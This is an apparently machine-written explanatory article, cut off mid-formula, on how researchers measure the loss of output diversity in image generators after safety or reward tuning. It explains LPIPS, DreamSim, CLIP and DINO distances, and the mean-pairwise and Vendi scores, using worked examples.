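# Measuring output diversity in image generators before and after safety tuning

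## Image generators, safety tuning and what diversity means

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers commonly train it in two stages. The first is long and uses a very large collection of images. The second is shorter and makes the pictures more attractive, matches them more closely to the prompt, or stops the network from depicting things such as nudity. As a side effect, the second stage can make the generator produce nearly the same picture each time it gets the same prompt. Researchers call this a loss of output diversity and measure it by comparing the generator before the tuning under study (the base model) with the same generator after it (the tuned model).

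However, "diversity" has several meanings in this literature, and much of the tuning that researchers have studied is not safety tuning. Both points affect how to interpret the numbers.

### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical tutorial, summarises the principle as "noise in, data out". Training gradually adds random noise to real images until nothing recognisable remains, and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to gradually turn it into a picture.

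McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, set out the procedure for a flow model. Let x be the image, and let t be a time that runs from 1 (all noise) to 0 (a clean picture). The prompt enters as c, its embedding: the list of numbers by which a separate network, the text encoder, represents the text. The image then follows the equation

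dx = v_θ(x; t, c) dt, with x(1) = ε,

where ε is the random starting noise and v_θ, the velocity, is the trained network with its weights θ. A computer approximates this path in short steps:

x_{i+1} = x_i + (t_{i+1} − t_i) · v_θ(x_i; t_i, c).

At each step, the network takes the current noisy image, the time and the prompt, and returns a direction towards the average of the clean images consistent with those inputs. The program moves the image slightly in that direction and repeats. McAllister and colleagues used 40 steps in their training runs.

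In this version nothing random happens after the draw of ε. The seed, a number that fixes the random starting noise, therefore fixes the picture as well: the same model, settings, prompt and seed give the same image, and a new seed gives a new one. (Some samplers add fresh noise along the way, in which case the seed has to fix that noise too.)

Diffusion models form a picture from coarse to fine, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) generated groups of images that shared the first part of their generation path and then separated. Images that shared more of the path were more alike, and the first third of the steps, when the images still look like noise, accounted for about 66% of the total change in diversity.

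Different seeds should lead to different pictures because a prompt leaves most of the picture open. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a cookie in a bakery", which doesn't specify the cookie's shape, colour or texture, so a round cookie and a square one are both correct. The generator has to fill in the missing details, and it may always do so in the same way. In an example from *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025), "a wedding cake" may come out tall, tiered and white every time.

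### Ways to change what a generator produces

Developers can intervene at several points. They can filter unwanted images out of the training data. Reward tuning trains an existing model to raise a score that predicts human preference, while preference tuning trains it directly on people's choices between images. Concept erasure edits a model so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style. Developers can also retrain the text encoder so that a harmful request reaches the image network as a harmless one. Finally, they can steer the model at sampling time by adding a term to the velocity at each step to pull the image towards or away from a chosen property.

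Steering doesn't change a model's weights. Reward tuning, preference tuning, concept erasure and text-encoder retraining all change the weights of a finished model. Filtering affects the weights from the start of training, so there may be no unfiltered version of the model to use as a baseline.

Only some of these methods aim at safety. Safety tuning means changing a model's weights so that it stops producing harmful images, and it includes concept erasure and retraining the text encoder. Reward and preference tuning usually have other goals, such as the more beautiful images, nicer composition and more expressive lighting that McAllister and colleagues list. Filtering and steering can serve either purpose. A drop in variety after reward tuning is therefore direct evidence about the effect of tuning for attractive images, but at best indirect evidence about the effect of safety tuning.

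Some narrowing is also intended. In McAllister and colleagues' account, the second stage of training concentrates the model's outputs on desirable regions, so a drop in ugly pictures is expected. The concern is losing good ones. Steering can also narrow the output. Classifier-free guidance, a common setting that strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling, can improve quality but reduce diversity without changing the weights. If the base and tuned models run at different guidance settings, the comparison mixes the effects of guidance and tuning.

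### Three meanings of diversity

Within-prompt diversity is how much images differ when the prompt is fixed and only the seed changes. Of the three kinds of diversity, it is the closest to what a user notices when running the same prompt again. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports it as the average distance between pairs of images, using LPIPS (a learned distance between two images) among other measures.

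Diversity across prompts is how much images differ over a collection of different prompts. Much of it comes from the prompts themselves. A generator that can draw exactly one dog and exactly one castle will look fairly varied on a list that asks for both. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate the two sources with a formula from information theory:

H(X) = H(X | T) + I(X; T).

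H(X) is the total variety of the images X. H(X | T) is the variety that remains once the prompts T are known, and I(X; T) is the part that the prompts account for. One demonstration compared two sets of pictures of a dog with a bird. The first set showed many breeds under similar prompts, while the second showed the same dog and bird in many different scenes. Standard diversity scores, which ignore the prompts, were higher for the second set, but scores that take the prompts into account were higher for the first.

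Variety across prompts can also fail by itself. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, analysed more than 750,000 images from the commercial generator Midjourney and found "default images", near-identical pictures produced for many unrelated prompts. They can appear when a prompt contains a term the model has not learned.

Rassin and colleagues found that two models can be equally diverse across several prompts for the same concept but differ on single prompts. They used a language model to list attributes for 100 common concepts, such as the shape of a cookie or the state of an umbrella, and a second model to identify those attributes in the generated images. They then scored how evenly the values were spread, from 0 when every image shares one value to 1 when all values are equally common. DeepFloyd-M and Stable Diffusion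 1.1 both scored 0.64 when the researchers pooled six prompts for each concept, but on single prompts DeepFloyd-M scored 0.49 and Stable Diffusion 1.1 scored 0.54.

The remaining meaning of diversity is coverage, which compares the generated images with a reference set, often the training data. The usual measure is recall, which *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) describes as the fraction of the training data's range that the generator covers. Good coverage does not guarantee variety among the images themselves. In *The Vendi Score* (2022), a diffusion model trained on photographs of cats covered 52% of the reference distribution but still scored low on internal diversity. Rassin and colleagues also object that the reference images may not be diverse. Safety tuning complicates coverage further, because a model that no longer draws nudity must cover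 less of any reference set that contains it. That loss is the purpose of the tuning, unlike a loss of variety for the prompt "a house".

### Modes and mode collapse

The images that a model produces for one prompt often fall into clusters. Each cluster of similar images is a mode, and Liu and colleagues, in the *DiverseGRPO* paper, write the model's output for a prompt p as a weighted mixture of them:

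π(x | p) = w₁π₁(x | p) + w₂π₂(x | p) + … + w_Kπ_K(x | p).

The weight w_k is the probability that an image falls into mode k, and the weights add up to 1. Mode collapse is the loss of most modes, so that different seeds give nearly the same picture. Some researchers, including Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), call it diversity collapse. Their paper, *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, shows two versions of Stable Diffusion producing repetitive subjects and compositions after reward tuning. Mode collapse differs from semantic collapse, the term *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* uses when the content becomes unrecognisable.

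The term "mode collapse" is older than diffusion models. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a design that trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data. They warned that a generator that trains too long against an unchanged discriminator may map too many noise values to the same image, which they called "the Helvetica scenario". *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the "modes" are the peaks of the data distribution, and that a collapsed generator reproduces only a few of them. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) adds that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common, for instance when many images show different views of the same dog. Tuned diffusion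 models show the same symptom, but the causes differ because these models usually have no discriminator and lose modes that their base models had.

An invented example shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. Suppose that for the prompt "a cup of tea on a table", the base model draws the cup from above in half of its images and from the side in the other half. After tuning, 95% of the images show it from above. Both before and after tuning, people rate the views from above 8.2 out of 10 on average and the side views 8.0.

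| | Base model (50/50) | Tuned model (95/5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two images show different views | 50% | 9.5% |
| Chance that four images all show the same view | 12.5% | 81% |
| Chance that twenty images include no side view | about one in a million | 36% |
| Evenness of the two views (0 to 1, as in *GRADE*) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Average rating of an image | 8.10 | 8.19 |

Every image from the tuned model can be sharp, pleasant and true to the prompt even when the model's output has become less diverse. A person who judges the images one by one finds nothing wrong, and the average rating even goes up slightly. Detecting the loss of diversity requires measuring the images as a set.

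Total collapse is easy to spot because, as *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) points out, a few samples will all be identical. Partial collapse is harder to see. In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to a die that supposedly has 1,000 sides. If 1,000 rolls give only ten different results, there is good reason to doubt that it does, but no single roll would raise that doubt.

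The definition of diversity also decides whether the tea example counts as a loss at all. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, call a set of images perfectly diverse if every possible value of every relevant attribute appears at least once. If the viewpoint is the only attribute of interest, a hundred images from the tuned model would almost certainly pass, since one side view is enough. A measure of evenness drops by more than two thirds. (Albuquerque and colleagues regard their ideal as out of reach for any realistic sample, and in practice test one chosen attribute at a time.)

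### Why lost variety matters

The most obvious reason to want diverse outputs is creative work. Liu, Huang and colleagues name digital art, advertising and game design as fields that depend on novelty. A designer who asks for ten drafts wants to choose among them, but has no real choice if they are nearly identical.

Another reason to measure diversity is the range of people who appear in the pictures. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* notes that "a doctor" may consistently come out as a man in a white coat, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that "a teacher" produced mostly women. In Rassin and colleagues' tests, FLUX.1-dev drew "a princess at a children's party" as white, with a dress and a tiara, so consistently that it scored 0.22 out of 1 for diversity. If tuning favours whatever is already most common, it will strengthen these defaults.

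Developers also use generated images as training data for other systems. Dombrowski and colleagues argue that synthetic data should be at least as diverse as the data used to train the generator. By their measure, none of the current models they tested exceeded 77% of its training set's diversity. Those models generated images from category labels or with no instruction, so the figure does not apply directly to text prompts. Limited diversity is still a concern there, because a network trained on teacup images from the tuned model above will have few side views to learn from.

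These findings describe models as their developers released them, so on their own they are weak evidence about the effect of tuning. Newer generators tend to produce less varied images. On single prompts, Rassin and colleagues' diversity score falls from 0.54 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 0.32 for FLUX.1-dev. Tuning may not be the cause, because the two models also differ in size and training data, and Rassin and colleagues trace much of the low diversity to training captions that leave out details visible in the image. Isolating the effect of tuning requires comparing the same generator before and after it.

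## How LPIPS and similar measures compare two images

To measure how varied a set of images is, researchers usually start by comparing pairs. They need a number that is small when two images look alike and large when they do not. The simplest measure adds up the squared differences between corresponding pixels, but it matches human vision poorly. For example, Zhang, Isola and colleagues point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little.

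LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares the features that a neural network computes from two images. Despite the word "similarity" in its name, LPIPS is a distance, so identical images score 0 and a higher score means that the images are less alike.

### The LPIPS calculation

LPIPS uses a network already trained to name the objects in photographs, usually AlexNet or VGG. The network processes an image in layers. Each layer outputs a grid with a list of numbers at every position, one per channel. A channel responds to a certain pattern, such as an edge in an early layer or a patch of fur in a later one. The AlexNet version of LPIPS uses five layers, with 1,152 channels in total.

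The calculation has six steps:

1. Pass both images through the network and keep the output of each chosen layer.
2. At every position, scale the list of channel values so that its length is 1.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, position by position.
4. Multiply the difference in each channel by a learned weight.
5. Square the results and add them up over the channels.
6. Average over all positions in a layer, then add up the layers.

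As a formula:

d(x, x₀) = Σ_l (1 / (H_l · W_l)) · Σ_{i,j} ‖ w_l ⊙ (ŷ^l_{ij} − ŷ^l_{0,ij}) ‖²

The distance between images x and x₀ is d. The index l runs over the layers, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of the grid in layer l. The indices i and j give the row and column of a position in that grid. The scaled list of channel values at that position is ŷ^l_{ij} for x and ŷ^l_{0,ij} for x₀. The list w_l holds one weight for each channel in the layer. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squares.

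In an invented case with one layer, one position and two channels, the first image gives the values (3, 4) and the second gives (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so scaling them to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the difference is (−0.2, 0.2). With both weights at 1, the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With weights of 0.5 and 0, the second channel drops out and the distance is (0.5 × −0.2)² = 0.01. An image with the values (6, 8) would be at distance 0 from the first one, because scaling keeps only the proportions between channels.

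The third step averages the differences at each position. Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) note in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* that this assumes the positions in the two images correspond, which may not hold if one image is a shifted or rotated version of the other. If one picture has a tree on the left and a house on the right, and another has them the other way round, LPIPS compares the tree with the house on both sides. It can then return a large distance, which would count as variety, although the content is the same.

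### The human judgements behind the weights

Zhang and colleagues learned the weights from a dataset they built for the purpose, the Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity dataset (BAPPS). They cut 64-by-64-pixel patches out of photographs and made two distorted versions of each. People on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw each original patch with both versions and chose the version closer to the original. They made roughly 484,000 choices, taking about three seconds for each.

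Some of the distortions were traditional, such as noise, blur, colour shifts, small spatial shifts and JPEG compression. Others were typical artefacts left by 96 small neural networks, which the researchers had trained for tasks such as removing noise. A separate part of the dataset, used only for testing, contains the outputs of real image-processing programs that enlarge images (superresolution), colour black-and-white ones, sharpen blurred video or fill in missing video frames.

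To learn the weights, Zhang and colleagues left the classifier itself unchanged. They added a small helper network, G, that takes the two distances d₀ and d₁ (from the original patch to each distorted version) and predicts which version a person would choose. Training minimised

L = −h · log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) · log(1 − G(d₀, d₁)),

where h records the human choice as 0 or 1, or as 0.5 if the two judges of a training example disagreed. The loss is small when the prediction is close to h, so training moved the channel weights towards values whose distances predict people's choices. The helper network plays no part in the finished measure. No weight could fall below zero, since a larger difference in some feature should never bring two images closer together. In the AlexNet version about half of the weights ended up at exactly zero, including 80% of those in the first layer and 28% in the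 last.

### How often LPIPS agrees with people

The usual test is the two-alternative score. For each original patch, a measure's score is the share of human judges who chose the version with the smaller measured distance from the original. If four out of five judges chose that version, the measure scores 80%, and if only one did, it scores 20%. Guessing gives 50% on average. People also score below 100%, because they disagree with each other. If a fraction p of judges chooses one version, two randomly chosen judges agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% for a four-to-one split.

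The table gives the scores that Zhang and colleagues report for people, for LPIPS (AlexNet with learned weights) and for plain pixel differences.

| Type of distortion | People | LPIPS | Pixel differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional (noise, blur, shifts and so on) | 80.8% | 73.9% | 59.9% |
| Artefacts of small neural networks | 84.4% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| Superresolution programs | 73.4% | 71.5% | 64.7% |
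| Colouring programs | 68.8% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Video sharpening and frame-filling programs | 67–69% | 61–63% | 55–58% |
| All six test sets | 73.9% | 69.8% | 63.2% |

The first two rows make LPIPS look better than it is, because its weights were trained on the same kinds of distortion. On the real programs it averages 65.3%, a little over halfway from pixel differences (60.3%) to people (69.5%). Most of this performance comes from the classifier. With every LPIPS weight set to 1, AlexNet scores 68.9% over all six sets, while a network with random features scores 64.3%. Retraining all of AlexNet on the human choices raised its score on the distortions used in training but lowered its score on the real programs to 64.3%.

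The two-alternative score checks only which of two distances is smaller. A measure that puts the two versions at 0.30 and 0.31 scores the same as one that puts them at 0.10 and 0.70. Diversity scores average the distances themselves, so their size matters. Hepburn, Santos-Rodriguez and Portilla (2024), in *Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions*, also criticise a cruder version of the test, which records only whether the measure agreed with the majority and so treats a unanimous vote like a near-tie. They propose estimating from both distances how the votes are likely to split, then checking how well this predicts the actual votes.

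A more serious limitation for measuring diversity is that both candidates in a BAPPS question are damaged copies of the same small patch. A 512 by 512 pixel picture contains 64 such patches, so the judges rarely saw a whole object and never saw a whole composition. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep the judgements on low-level features rather than meaning. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), for instance, still uses BAPPS to test low-level similarity. But two teacups generated from different seeds are separate pictures. The BAPPS scores are good evidence that LPIPS can rank distortions of one image, but they don't show whether it can rank different pictures of one subject. Separate experiments are also needed to test whether people see more variety in a set of images with larger LPIPS distances.

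### Better classifiers can make worse distances

AlexNet dates from 2012, and later networks classify images far more accurately, so one might expect them to give better distances too. Among the networks Zhang and colleagues compared, those with features better suited to classification also tended to match human judgments of similarity more closely.

Kumar and colleagues trained 722 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and computed each one's two-alternative score on BAPPS without learned weights. The score rose with classification accuracy at first and then fell. ResNet-6, a very shallow network, scored 69.1, whereas ResNet-200, a much deeper and more accurate one, scored 67.6. Past the peak, accuracy and score had a correlation of −0.84. Stopping the training of ResNet-200 after a few passes through the data raised its score to 69.5 but lowered its accuracy.

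The usable range of these scores is narrow, from about 64 for an untrained network to about 74 for people, so the 1.5-point gap between ResNet-6 and ResNet-200 is a noticeable part of it. When Kumar and colleagues learned channel weights for both networks from the human choices, the gap shrank to 0.8 points.

It is still unclear why more accurate classifiers do worse as perceptual measures. Kumar and colleagues found no link between a network's score and its sensitivity to distortions, which is evidence against the guess that accurate classifiers do worse because they learn to ignore blur and noise. They also tried averaging each layer's features over the whole image before comparing them, so that positions didn't need to match. This raised ResNet-6's score from 69.1 to 69.7, but the more accurate networks still did worse. The continued use of AlexNet and VGG is therefore less odd than it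 looks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep-network features at all.

### What an LPIPS value means

An LPIPS value of 0.40 is hard to interpret without example images. *FouRA* (Borse, Kadambi and colleagues, 2024) studies adapters, small sets of extra weights that teach a generator a new style from a few dozen pictures. Such adapters can make a generator repeatedly copy those pictures, so Borse and colleagues needed a way to detect near-duplicates. They show pairs of generated images with their LPIPS distances, and a pair they describe as very similar still scores 0.35.

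This is less surprising given the formula. LPIPS counts mismatches at every position, and two pictures of almost the same fox in almost the same pose will still have hairs in different places. Values near 0 are therefore typical of copies of one image, not of separate images, even very similar ones.

In practice, scores for separate images fall in a narrow range. Borse and colleagues' averages over pairs of images with different seeds run from about 0.38 to 0.52 (they print them multiplied by 100). In one test on a painting style, a standard adapter averaged 0.383 and their own method 0.442. The standard adapter's score is 13% lower if measured from zero, but 64% lower if measured from 0.35, where the images already look very similar. The 64% figure is only a rough guide, because 0.35 comes from a single pair in a single style. Still, a drop of a few hundredths can be a substantial loss of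 variety, and calculating the percentage from zero will understate it.

The reference values also apply to only one set-up. The AlexNet and VGG versions of LPIPS have different features and learned weights, so a value from one has no fixed equivalent in the other.

### Distances between CLIP or DINO embeddings

Another approach drops the grid of positions. A network turns each image into a single embedding, and the distance depends on the angle between the two embeddings a and b:

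D(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so the measure is called cosine distance. The distance is 0 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The two most common networks for this are CLIP and DINO. CLIP learned from captioned images to place each image near its caption, so its embedding mostly reflects the kind of content that captions mention. DINO learned from images alone, and its features carry information about objects and their parts. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) reports that such embeddings predict well which categories of object people consider alike, but tend to neglect colour and layout. When the tree and the house swap sides, the CLIP distance may be close to zero while the LPIPS distance is large. The CLIP distance may also fail to reflect that a tuned model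 has started to draw every teacup from the same angle.

### DreamSim

Fu and colleagues built DreamSim to measure similarity at a level between patches and categories. They generated its training images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using short prompts of the form "An image of a" followed by a category. People saw three images from the same prompt and chose which of two was more similar to the third. The images differed in features such as pose, viewpoint, number of items and object shape. These comparisons are much closer than those in BAPPS to what measuring within-prompt diversity requires.

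The researchers started with 100,000 such triplets and collected votes in ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. The final dataset, NIGHTS, contains 20,019 triplets with an average of seven unanimous votes each. On these triplets, DINO and OpenCLIP, the open-source counterpart of CLIP, both matched people's choices more often than LPIPS did, though even DINO's choices differed from people's about 10% of the time.

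DreamSim joins the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP and takes the cosine distance between the results. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the three networks with a small number of extra weights, equal to about 0.67% of each network's parameters. If Δ is the distance to the image that people rejected minus the distance to the image that they chose, the training loss is

L = max(0, 0.05 − Δ).

The loss is zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05, and otherwise training pushes the two distances apart. The tuned measure agreed with people on 96.16% of NIGHTS triplets.

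DreamSim's score on NIGHTS is not directly comparable with LPIPS's 69.8% on BAPPS. NIGHTS contains only questions on which everybody agreed, so a perfect measure could reach 100%, while the people who judged BAPPS agreed with each other only 73.9% of the time. DreamSim's score is also little guide to its performance on questions where people disagreed, which made up a large part of the original 100,000.

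To test what DreamSim responds to, Fu and colleagues removed elements of the images and measured how far its agreement with people fell. Foreground objects mattered more than the background. Removing colour, shading or structure had a clear effect, but flipping an image had little. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) also notes that DreamSim penalises flaws in prominent objects more than flaws in the background. A generator that varied only its backgrounds might therefore look less diverse by DreamSim than by LPIPS.

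DreamSim has done well outside its own training data on a task where positions in the two images cannot match. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) compared pairs of real crops from the same texture with pairs of one real crop and one generated imitation. The distance between the two real crops should be smaller, and this held more consistently for DreamSim than for LPIPS or a third measure called DISTS.

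### Texture, layout and content

| Measure | What it compares | What it responds to most |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | Features at matching positions, over several layers | Local colour and texture, including where they are in the frame |
| CLIP distance | One embedding per image | Content, with less weight on colour and layout |
| DINO distance | One embedding per image | Objects and their parts, with less weight on colour and layout |
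| DreamSim | Joined and tuned embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP | Foreground objects and content, but also colour and layout |

LPIPS rises both when objects move and when only the texture changes, so readers cannot tell from the score alone which happened. Fu and colleagues therefore count it among the measures that fail to capture layout, pose and content.

The choice of measure matters less in some comparisons than in others. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 system configurations on how closely their generated illustrations matched the real next page of a story. Average DreamSim distance and average CLIP similarity agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.982 (negative because one is a distance and the other a similarity). But DreamSim is partly built from CLIP, and system averages can agree even if the two measures rank many individual pairs differently.

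A single number also cannot capture every kind of similarity. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) showed people three generated images and asked which was the odd one out in a named respect, such as lighting, pose or background. Two people gave the same answer 67.5% of the time. DreamSim matched a person's answer 50.5% of the time and LPIPS 46.2%, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Both measures pick the same image whichever respect is named, and their low scores reflect this more than any failure to judge overall similarity.

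Wang and colleagues trained a measure that lets users specify in words which aspect of two images to compare. In one demonstration, they used it to compare each frame of a video with the first as the camera circled a teacup. Overall similarity changed mostly with the camera angle and a patch of sunshine that appeared halfway through. Similarity in the number of cups hardly changed, but similarity in handle position changed sharply as the handle moved from right to left.

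## How a set of images gets a diversity score

A distance measures how different two images are, but comparing a base model with a tuned one requires a single number for each set of images. Some scores use only the similarities among the generated images. Others also need a reference set, which can be training photographs or the base model's output.

### Mean pairwise distance

The most common score is the average distance over all pairs of images. For n images x₁, …, x_n from one prompt,

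D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j),

where d can be LPIPS, DreamSim or any other distance. Fifty images give 1,225 pairs. To measure within-prompt diversity, researchers calculate D for each prompt separately and then average over the prompts. With LPIPS as the distance, the result is pairwise LPIPS.

The mean pairwise distance is simple, and its expected value is the same for ten images as for a thousand. However, large distances between clusters can make up for duplicates within them. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) compare two ways of placing 16 points in a unit square. The mean distance is 0.71 when the points are spread evenly and 0.91, the highest possible value, when four points are placed at each corner. A generator that produces only four very different images could therefore score higher than one that never repeats an image.

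The mean also changes less with each added mode, an objection that *The Vendi Score* raises. Suppose a model produces m equally common modes, with distance 0 inside a mode and 1 between modes. The expected mean distance is then 1 − 1/m, which is 0.875 for eight modes and 0.75 for four. Losing half of the eight modes lowers the score by only 14%.

### The Vendi score

Ecologists often describe a population by its effective number of species. Ten equally common species count as ten, but if one of them makes up nearly the whole population, the effective number is close to one. The Vendi score applies the same idea to images, which don't come sorted into species, by working from their similarities:

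1. Fill an n-by-n matrix K with the similarity of every pair of images, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common.
2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n of the result. They are never negative and add up to 1.
4. Take the exponential of their entropy: VS = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i), counting 0 log 0 as 0.

Roughly, each eigenvalue is the share of the set that lies along one independent direction of variation. In the simplest case, the images form groups of exact duplicates and the groups have nothing in common. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves that the non-zero eigenvalues are then the groups' shares of the set. The score is 1 if all the images are identical and n if all n are completely different.

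A small example shows how the score differs from the mean distance. Set A has two copies each of two pictures that are at distance 1 from each other, so its six pairs of images have distances 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Set B has four different images, each at distance 2/3 from the others. Both sets have a mean distance of 2/3.

In this example, the similarity is 1 minus the distance. For Set A, the rows of K are (1, 1, 0, 0) twice and (0, 0, 1, 1) twice. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, so the score is exp(log 2) = 2.0. For Set B, K has 1 on the diagonal and 1/3 everywhere else. The eigenvalues of K/4 are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, so the score is exp(½ log 2 + ½ log 6) = 3.46.

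Set C has four pictures of a teacup, one for each combination of two viewpoints and two colours. Two different images have similarity 0.5 if they share a viewpoint or a colour, and 0 if they share neither.

| Set | Mean distance | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two pictures, each twice | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| B: four equally different pictures | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 3.46 |
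| C: two viewpoints times two colours | 0.667 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 0 | 2.83 |

Set A could also consist of teacups, with every red cup drawn from above and every blue cup from the side. In Set C, color and viewpoint vary independently. The Vendi score is higher for Set C, but the mean distance is the same for both sets because correlations between features don't affect it.

The Vendi score requires the similarity matrix K to be positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. Similarities based on LPIPS distances don't always meet this requirement. For example, if the distances between three images are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, subtracting each from 1 gives similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The resulting matrix has a slightly negative eigenvalue, so the logarithm used in the score is undefined. Researchers therefore usually compute the Vendi score from embeddings and measure similarity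 by the cosine of the angle between them or a Gaussian function of their distance.

The Vendi score, or "effective number of images", is meaningful mainly in comparison with another set scored in exactly the same way. If 50 images all have an LPIPS distance of 0.45 from one another, which is fairly high for separate pictures from one prompt, their similarities are all 0.55 and the Vendi score is about 11, even though none of the images is a copy of another.

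### How much rare images count

The standard Vendi score weights each kind of image by how common it is. Pasarkar and Dieng consider this a drawback when some kinds are much rarer than others. In one of their examples, a set contains four classes of shapes, some of them very rare, but scores only about 3. They define a family of scores with an adjustable order q:

VS_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^{1/(1−q)}.

The standard score is the limit as the order q approaches 1. Orders below 1 give more weight to rare images, and orders above 1 to common ones. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. The order-2 version, called the Rényi Kernel Entropy (RKE) score, is quicker to calculate because it needs only the sum of the squared similarities.

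The choice of order greatly affects the score when a model has partly collapsed. In the invented example from the first section, the base model shows teacups from the side and from above equally often, while the tuned model shows them from above 95% of the time. If the two views are treated as completely dissimilar, the base model scores 2 at every order, and the tuned model scores 1.85 at order 0.1, 1.22 at order 1 and 1.05 at infinite order. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. A low order is good for checking whether a mode still exists but poor for judging whether a user will see it. The side view is ten times rarer in the tuned model, yet the score at order 0.1 falls only from 2 to 1.85.

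Scores of different orders are not interchangeable. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports a Vendi score of 889 and an RKE score of 34 for the same diffusion model trained on ImageNet.

### Requirements that no common score meets

Mironov and Prokhorenkova propose three requirements for a diversity score. If some distances grow and none shrink, the score must go up (monotonicity). If a duplicate replaces a distinct image, the score must go down (uniqueness). A small change in the distances must not make the score jump (continuity). None of the existing measures they examined meets all three. The mean distance fails on uniqueness, as the square with the full corners shows.

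The Vendi score fails on monotonicity, meaning that it can fall when images become less similar. In one counterexample, three embeddings lie on a circle, and moving one further away from the other two lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. With cosine similarity, embeddings that point in opposite directions count as lying along the same line, so moving past a right angle can reduce the measured variety. The score can also change in the wrong direction when no similarities are negative. Suppose images P and Q have similarity 0 to each other, and each has similarity 0.6 to image R. Raising the similarity of P and Q to 0.1 should lower the diversity, but the Vendi score rises from 2.26 to 2.30. These are small effects in constructed cases, and they are a reason not to read much into small differences in the score.

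Mironov and Prokhorenkova also constructed two measures that do meet all three requirements, but both take far too long to compute for large sets. A more practical candidate appeared in October 2026. Ban, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Kernel Diversity*, place a hill of fixed volume at each embedding and measure the total volume that the hills cover together. A duplicate adds nothing, because its hill coincides with one already there. For two images at distance r the score is

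1 + r / √(r² + 4σ²),

which rises from 1 for identical images towards 2 for very different ones. The setting σ decides how far apart two images have to be to count as separate. Ban and colleagues prove that the measure meets the three requirements for points in ordinary Euclidean space, and they give a fast approximation. Research on tuned image generators up to now has relied on the older scores.

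### Scores that pool several prompts

All the scores so far can mislead when a set mixes images from different prompts. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested one diffusion model at two guidance settings. The model generates images from category labels, which act as prompts here. With strong guidance, the images within each category were visibly more alike, and the Vendi score for each category was lower. But when all categories were scored together, strong guidance gave a higher score with almost every embedding tested. The overall score mostly measured how much the categories differed from one another. A before-and-after comparison that pools prompts could therefore show an increase in diversity even if the images for every prompt became less diverse.

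The safest remedy is to generate several images for each prompt, score each prompt separately and average the results. Jalali and colleagues offer an alternative for sets with only one image per prompt. Their Conditional Vendi score uses a second similarity matrix K_T for the prompts, multiplies it entry by entry with the image matrix K_X, and subtracts the entropy due to the prompts:

exp( H(K_X ⊙ K_T / n) − H(K_T / n) ),

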